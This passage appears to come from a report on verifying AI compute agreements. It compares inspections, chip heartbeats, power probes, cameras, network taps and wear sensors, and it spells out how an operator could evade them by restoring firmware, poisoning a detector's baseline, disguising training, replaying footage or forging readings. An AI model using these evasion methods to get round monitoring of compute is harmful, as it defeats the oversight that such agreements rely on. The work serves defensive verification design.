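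Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different kinds of evidence. Uranium particles lodge in cracks and ducts, and a laboratory can identify a single one years later. Such traces can start an investigation even if the inspected country doesn't fully cooperate. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* reports that the IAEA found uranium particles at two other undeclared sites, and that Iran refused to cooperate with the agency's inquiries.

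Illicit computing is more like the activities that worried the critics. It leaves no dust, and an operator can delete the files or move them elsewhere. If restoration takes five days, a 24-day procedure would let an operator restore its entire fleet with 19 days to spare. A long delay would be tolerable only for tampering that leaves a permanent mark in a chip the operator cannot replace.

### Cost, leaks and espionage

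Random inspections need staff who are always ready to travel. If 20 sites each had a visit every 90 days on average, there would be about 81 visits a year. If each visit took three days, a single team of inspectors would be busy two-thirds of the time, and operators who saw it at one site would know that no other site could be inspected until it finished. A second team would remove that certainty but would be idle for much of the year.

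Inspectors can save money by choosing the right balance between frequent visits and thorough ones. Avenhaus and Krieger work through an example with 100 sealed items, of which an operator has to falsify three. To keep the expected delay to 2.9 months, inspectors could visit four times during the year and check 40 items each time, or visit seven times and check 18. Five visits are cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit is between 8 and 20 times the cost of checking one item.

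Inspectors are generally more likely to catch reversible tampering if they spread the same number of chip checks over more visits. Suppose an operator has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips and keeps them altered for 90 days. If inspectors come every 90 days on average and examine 300 chips per visit, the operator has a 39 per cent chance of escaping detection. If they come twice as often and examine 150 chips per visit, that chance falls to 21 per cent. Whether the extra visits are worthwhile depends on the cost of travel, which may well exceed the cost of examining a few hundred chips.

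Leaks are a more serious objection, since a spy in the inspectorate could make every visit predictable. Drawing lots each morning helps because there is no list of future dates to steal. The inspectorate can publish the odds without weakening the system and keep only the day's result secret. Travel can still reveal an upcoming visit, but it reveals less if inspectors live in the region and hold long-term visas. The IAEA already has regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto.

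Inspectors can also travel more often than they inspect, so that their arrival is a less reliable sign of an inspection. Suppose a team travels to the operator's city every 15 days and draws lots on arrival, with a one in six chance of inspecting, so that it still inspects every 90 days on average. An operator that needs ten days to tamper with its chips and five to restore them would have no time left for illicit use if it restored them before every trip. If it left them tampered with during a trip, it would face a one in six chance of inspection. These extra trips would do little against an attack that took only minutes to reverse.

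If some leaks are unavoidable, inspectors can allow for them. Let p be the chance that an inspection detects altered chips and l the chance that the operator hears of it in time to restore them. The chance of escape becomes

exp(−p × (1 − l) × E/M)

If the operator is warned of half of all inspections and the rest always catch the tampering, it has a 61 per cent chance of completing one 90-day cycle without being caught and a 14 per cent chance of completing four. Those odds may still deter a company with a great deal to lose. However, the formula treats each leak as independent, whereas a well-placed informant would warn the operator every time.

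Operators may object, with some reason, that surprise visits are a pretext for espionage. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A data centre holds the weights of unreleased models and customers' private data, so its owner has at least as much to keep secret as the owner of a centrifuge plant.

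Nuclear agreements restrict what inspectors may do, partly to reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. A protocol between the UK and the IAEA (UK government, 2018) requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep the frequency and intensity of its work to the minimum needed for its purpose. These rules restrain honest inspectors but offer little protection against a state that has placed an agent on the inspection team.

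Another option is to keep inspectors out and have the operator's staff carry the camera. Gordon and colleagues rejected this for the centrifuge plant because staff could misrepresent where the equipment was or what it was measuring. A video call from a data centre would have the same weakness, since one row of racks looks much like another. Gordon and colleagues did consider fixed cameras practicable if inspectors could verify their location and view.

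Operators legitimately need some notice to clear screens and move confidential papers, but they could use the same time to hide tampering. Inspectors could reduce this conflict by having every chip sign its firmware measurement and newest log entry at the moment they announce the visit. The operator could then have its two hours, and inspectors would compare what they found with the signed record. This would catch an operator that restored its firmware after the announcement, unless it had copied the signing keys.

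## Monitoring between inspections

Monitoring covers the whole interval between inspections by sending evidence off the site as it arises. If every chip instead signs a statement of its condition when inspectors announce a visit, the statements show only the chips' condition at that moment. An operator can restore a chip's firmware and seals before an inspection, but it cannot withdraw a power reading that inspectors already hold.

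On-chip logs could do part of this monitoring, but current accelerators offer little support for them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed logging.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short signed message that a chip sends at regular intervals to show that it is present and working. Suppose the quickest physical attack needs the chip to be off for four hours, and heartbeats are due every hour. The chip will then miss at least three heartbeats during the attack. The operator may return it in perfect condition, but inspectors will still know when it was offline.

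Computer scientists devised protocols of this kind for networks of small devices, such as factory sensors. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues described one in *DARPA* (2016), short for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks. Every device broadcasts a periodic heartbeat and logs the heartbeats of all the others, and a verifier collects the logs later. The protocol assumes that opening a device takes it offline for hours or even weeks. A device can be offline unnoticed for at most one heartbeat interval, plus a small allowance for clock differences and message delays. An attacker who extracts the device's key can forge later heartbeats, but by then the other devices have recorded that one was missing. Like ERASMUS, the protocol needs clocks that software cannot turn back.

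The protocol also needs many messages, because every device has to receive messages from every other. A network of 10,000 devices would need roughly 100 million messages a round. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) reduced this to a number proportional to the number of devices. The same group presented a protocol of this kind at a conference as *SCAPI* (2017). One device issues a new secret in each round, and the others can obtain it only by proving that they have the previous one. A device that misses a round is permanently locked out.

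Each device holds the secrets for two rounds at a time, and both must expire before an attacker can read them, so a round can last at most half as long as the quickest attack. In one simulation, Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer allowed 2.5 minutes for passing on the secret and another 2.5 for choosing a new leader if the first had failed, which was enough to detect attacks lasting more than ten minutes. The main cause of false alarms was devices moving out of radio range, which would not happen to chips in a rack.

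Both protocols need at least one device that the attacker has not physically captured, and Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's can identify the compromised devices only if more than half of all devices are uncompromised. An operator of governed chips has all of them in its building, so it could capture every one. Inspectors should therefore receive the heartbeats directly, on equipment the operator cannot reach. The number of messages would then hardly matter, because 10,000 chips each sending 100 bytes a minute would produce only 17 kilobytes a second.

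Heartbeats should reveal altered boards and ion-beam edits, because both require removing the chip from its rack for hours. They miss attacks that leave the chip running or need only a quick restart, such as new firmware sent over the network or a voltage glitch at start-up. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude non-invasive attacks, partly because somebody would probably notice an oscilloscope attached to a device, but that is a poor assumption when the operator owns the building. An operator that copied the heartbeat key while the chip was running could forge every later heartbeat, just as it can forge attestations.

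A heartbeat would be harder to forge if producing it required computation. Monfared and colleagues studied timed puzzles, similar to the tasks for exposing decoys, that an outside server sends to a GPU at random times. A stolen key alone would not be enough to solve them. A late answer may also be a sign that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but it is much less informative when the chip has declared work to do. The puzzles also use computing time and electricity.

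### Absences among real faults

Chips also stop sending heartbeats when they break. In 2024, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or 8.6 a day. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have 5.4 a day, or about 485 in a 90-day interval. Some of these would be restarts too short to cause a missed heartbeat, while others might stop heartbeats from a whole server.

More recent figures are scarce. Later in 2024, Meta reported about 2.3 and 6.5 failures per thousand server-days for two research clusters built on an older chip, the A100. At those rates, a fleet of 1,250 eight-chip servers would have about three to eight failures a day. Neither set of figures covers the newest racks, in which 72 chips work as one unit.

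If inspectors knew the true failure rate, they could detect cheating by counting absences. A quarterly total of 485 would typically vary by about 22 in either direction by chance, so 100 extra absences would stand out. But if inspectors know only that the normal range is 260 to 730 a quarter, an operator with reliable hardware could add more than 450 absences without exceeding it. That is over four times the 100 chips in the earlier fine-tuning example. The operator could also alter chips during genuine repairs, which would add no absences.

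Inspectors should therefore examine the chips that fell silent, not just count them. Looking under a chip's heat sink takes 20 minutes, so examining 5.4 chips a day would take less than two hours. If every fault silenced a whole server of eight chips, 43 chips a day would fall silent and examining them all would take over 14 hours, so inspectors might examine a random quarter of them. If an operator altered 20 chips while they were silent, the chance that inspectors examined none of them would then be only 0.3 per cent.

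This would need an inspector at or near the site. Otherwise, the operator could keep each chip that had been absent sealed and switched off until the next visit. If 485 chips waited an average of 45 days each, the fleet would lose 2.4 per cent of its capacity. A power cut across the whole site would need a separate rule, such as an immediate inspection of 300 randomly chosen chips.

### Power

A power meter can detect illicit work without relying on the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200, a GPU closely related to the H100. A program learned what the current looked like when the GPU was idle or running a language model for users, and raised an alarm at anything else. The program was given no examples of training. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared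 work, with a median delay of three seconds.

Monitoring power use between inspections would expose an operator that trained with the safeguard disabled and stopped when inspectors arrived. Inspections alone could not catch this, however frequent they were. Monitoring would work whether the operator had disabled the safeguard with new firmware or a stolen key, because training draws power either way.

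False alarms would be a serious problem in a large fleet. The program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. At that rate, 10,000 probes would raise about 27,000 alarms a day, although an estimate based on a single alarm is very rough. A hidden training run would probably set off alarms on many chips together for hours, so inspectors could investigate only that pattern and ignore isolated alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but proves nothing by itself. The program cannot distinguish training from other undeclared work.

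The operator could also corrupt the recordings of normal work by running training while inspectors made them. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely. The corrupted program raised no extra alarms on declared work and still caught ordinary training more than 99 per cent of the time. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but it has to resemble the best-hidden training they want to catch. They also need to control what the chips run during the original recording.

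Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. Operators might also refuse to give inspectors the access needed for a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to detect this pattern. When no one tried to conceal the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

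An operator can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm every three years at each site. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Seventy-five days of it would therefore achieve as much as 20 to 39 days of ordinary training.

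These results come from simulated power data in which one run dominated the site. The simulation treated several small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background, so a meter of this kind would probably miss 100 chips fine-tuning a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same authors, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could be consistent with a power record. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work and see how much power it should have used.

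A site meter is also poor at detecting missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Removing 100 chips from a fleet of 10,000 would therefore lower the site's power draw by about 130 kilowatts, or 1 per cent, which ordinary changes in workload could easily mask. A meter on each server would work better, because removing one of a server's eight chips would lower that server's power draw by a much larger percentage.

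Outside monitoring is unlikely to find the missing chips at their new location either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that small data centres cannot be distinguished from outside by their power use, since large hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also draw a steady load. A hundred H100s would use about 130 kilowatts. Checking the grid also requires the electricity company's cooperation, and the company may belong to the state under suspicion.

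### Cameras and guards

Cameras can expose physical work on chips that a power meter might miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using them to show that nobody has tampered with chips, removed them, or interfered with the monitoring equipment. Data centres already have security cameras. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded people moving serial-number stickers.

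Inspectors would not need to watch every hour of footage if they matched each opening of a rack to a repair record. Twenty workstations altering 100 chips a day would require 100 removals a day, compared with about five for real faults. The footage could also show somebody fitting an interposer to a server or carrying in a decoy. It would not show new firmware arriving over the network, and it would help little once a chip reached a repair bench where a technician had a good reason to open it.

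An operator might replay old footage during the tampering. Inspectors could make this harder by placing a lamp in the camera's view and remotely making it flash in a random pattern. The operator would then have to add the right flashes to the false footage in real time.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes that monitors watch who enters the building, which devices they touch and how the monitoring equipment is wired. To reduce the risk of espionage, it suggests choosing monitors from diverse backgrounds who would watch one another. Twenty-four-hour guards cost far more than a visit every 90 days, but they could also examine chips that had missed heartbeats.

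### Network traffic

Network taps record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a period at random and have the operator submit the data from that period to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and the declared work. The operator can see every bit that goes to the inspectors, because an optical splitter gives it a copy.

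If the operator restored its chips after a hidden training run, it would still have to account for the traffic it had already committed to. The device also rewrites unused fields in each packet and evens out the timing, since either could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The taps can catch the results of hidden work as they leave, but not the work itself. A one-terabyte model could cross a 100-gigabit link in 80 seconds. Inspectors sampling random one-second periods from a 90-day interval would need to check nearly 4 per cent of the traffic for a 95 per cent chance of hitting those 80 seconds. A burst that large might attract attention anyway at a site that mostly sends text. Sending the model slowly over the 90 days would avoid the burst but put some of the model in every second of traffic, so even a few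 checks could find it. Both cases assume that the facility can reproduce the declared work closely enough to recognise anything extra, which is still a research problem.

The operator could avoid the network by carrying the model out on a drive, so the scheme relies on guards to search people leaving. The operator could also keep using the model inside the building. Taps on the links between chips might reveal the training directly, but they would have to handle far more data. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays on its internal network, so nobody can watch those links from outside.

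### Wear

Using a chip leaves a physical record because it gradually slows the transistors. Voltage traps electric charge in their insulating layers, so they take longer to switch. Engineers have used this effect to detect recycled chips sold as new. A typical sensor contains two identical circuits that switch back and forth continuously when powered. One runs whenever the chip does, and the other runs only during measurements, so a growing difference in their speeds indicates use.

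The best results come from simulations of an old 90-nanometre process. In 2016, Ujjwal Guin, Domenic Forte and Mark Tehranipoor reported that, in these simulations, their sensors could identify chips that had been used for only a few hours. Part of the slowing disappears when the power is off, and heat speeds up the recovery, so an operator could rest or warm a chip before an inspection, though the remaining damage is long-lasting.

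Wear is a better test of whether a chip is new than of how long it has worked. Chips slow as they wear, and in a common model the slowing grows with roughly the sixth root of the time in use. After 75 days, a new chip would have slowed about 68 per cent as much as it would after two years. For a chip that had already worked for two years, another 75 days would add less than 2 per cent to the slowing, which differences in temperature and workload could hide.

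A sensor could therefore reveal that the operator had used a spare chip that was supposed to be in storage, but not that a chip in daily use had trained a forbidden model, since permitted work also ages the chip. An operator might also falsify the reading as it leaves the chip, or deliberately age the reference circuit. No one appears to have published a test of whether these sensors can detect undeclared use of AI chips.

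### Tampering with the monitors

An operator that can alter and restore a chip may be able to do the same to a camera or a power probe. It would first choose a violation that few of the monitors can detect.

| Violation | Heartbeats | Current probe on each chip | Site power meter | Cameras | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering thousands of chips by hand, then training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | When results leave |
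| Changing firmware over the network, then training | No | Yes | Yes | No | When results leave |
| Training with copied attestation keys | No | Yes | Yes | Only while someone copies the keys | When results leave |
| Fine-tuning on 100 chips after a network attack | No | Yes | Probably not | No | When results leave |
| Using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose | No | No | No | No | If inspectors check the right data |

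The current probes are the most useful monitors against software attacks, so an operator would gain the most by defeating them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the last violation as the hardest to detect, because the chips do the kind of work the operator declared.

Tampering with a monitor is harder to undo than tampering with a chip if the monitor sends its readings off-site continuously. Restoring the monitor before the next inspection does not fill in the readings it failed to send, so the operator would have to supply believable false readings for as long as the monitor was altered. If a forgery had a 99.9 per cent chance of going undetected in any one hour, and the hours were independent, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of going undetected through 75 days of training. Three such forgeries, independent of one another, would have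 about a 0.5 per cent chance of all going undetected for that long.

The false readings would also have to agree with one another. If the power probe reported an idle server, the cooling system should not be removing ten kilowatts of heat from it, and the taps should not be recording thousands of answers to users. As the low-trust overview argues, even an attacker that has rehearsed on a copy has to defeat all the layers at once on every real attempt.

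Monitors that share a weakness give much less protection than this. A forgery that works perfectly in rehearsal may keep working for all 75 days, and one bribed technician might have access to every sensor. The parties could reduce the risk by buying monitors from different suppliers and sending their readings over separate links. Each monitor should also have its own battery, so one power cut cannot disable them all.

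Inspectors can also examine a monitor much more thoroughly than a governed chip. A current probe is simple and cheap, and the inspectors can own it. At each visit they could replace a random selection of probes and take the old ones away to cut open, which they could hardly do with thousands of the operator's accelerators.
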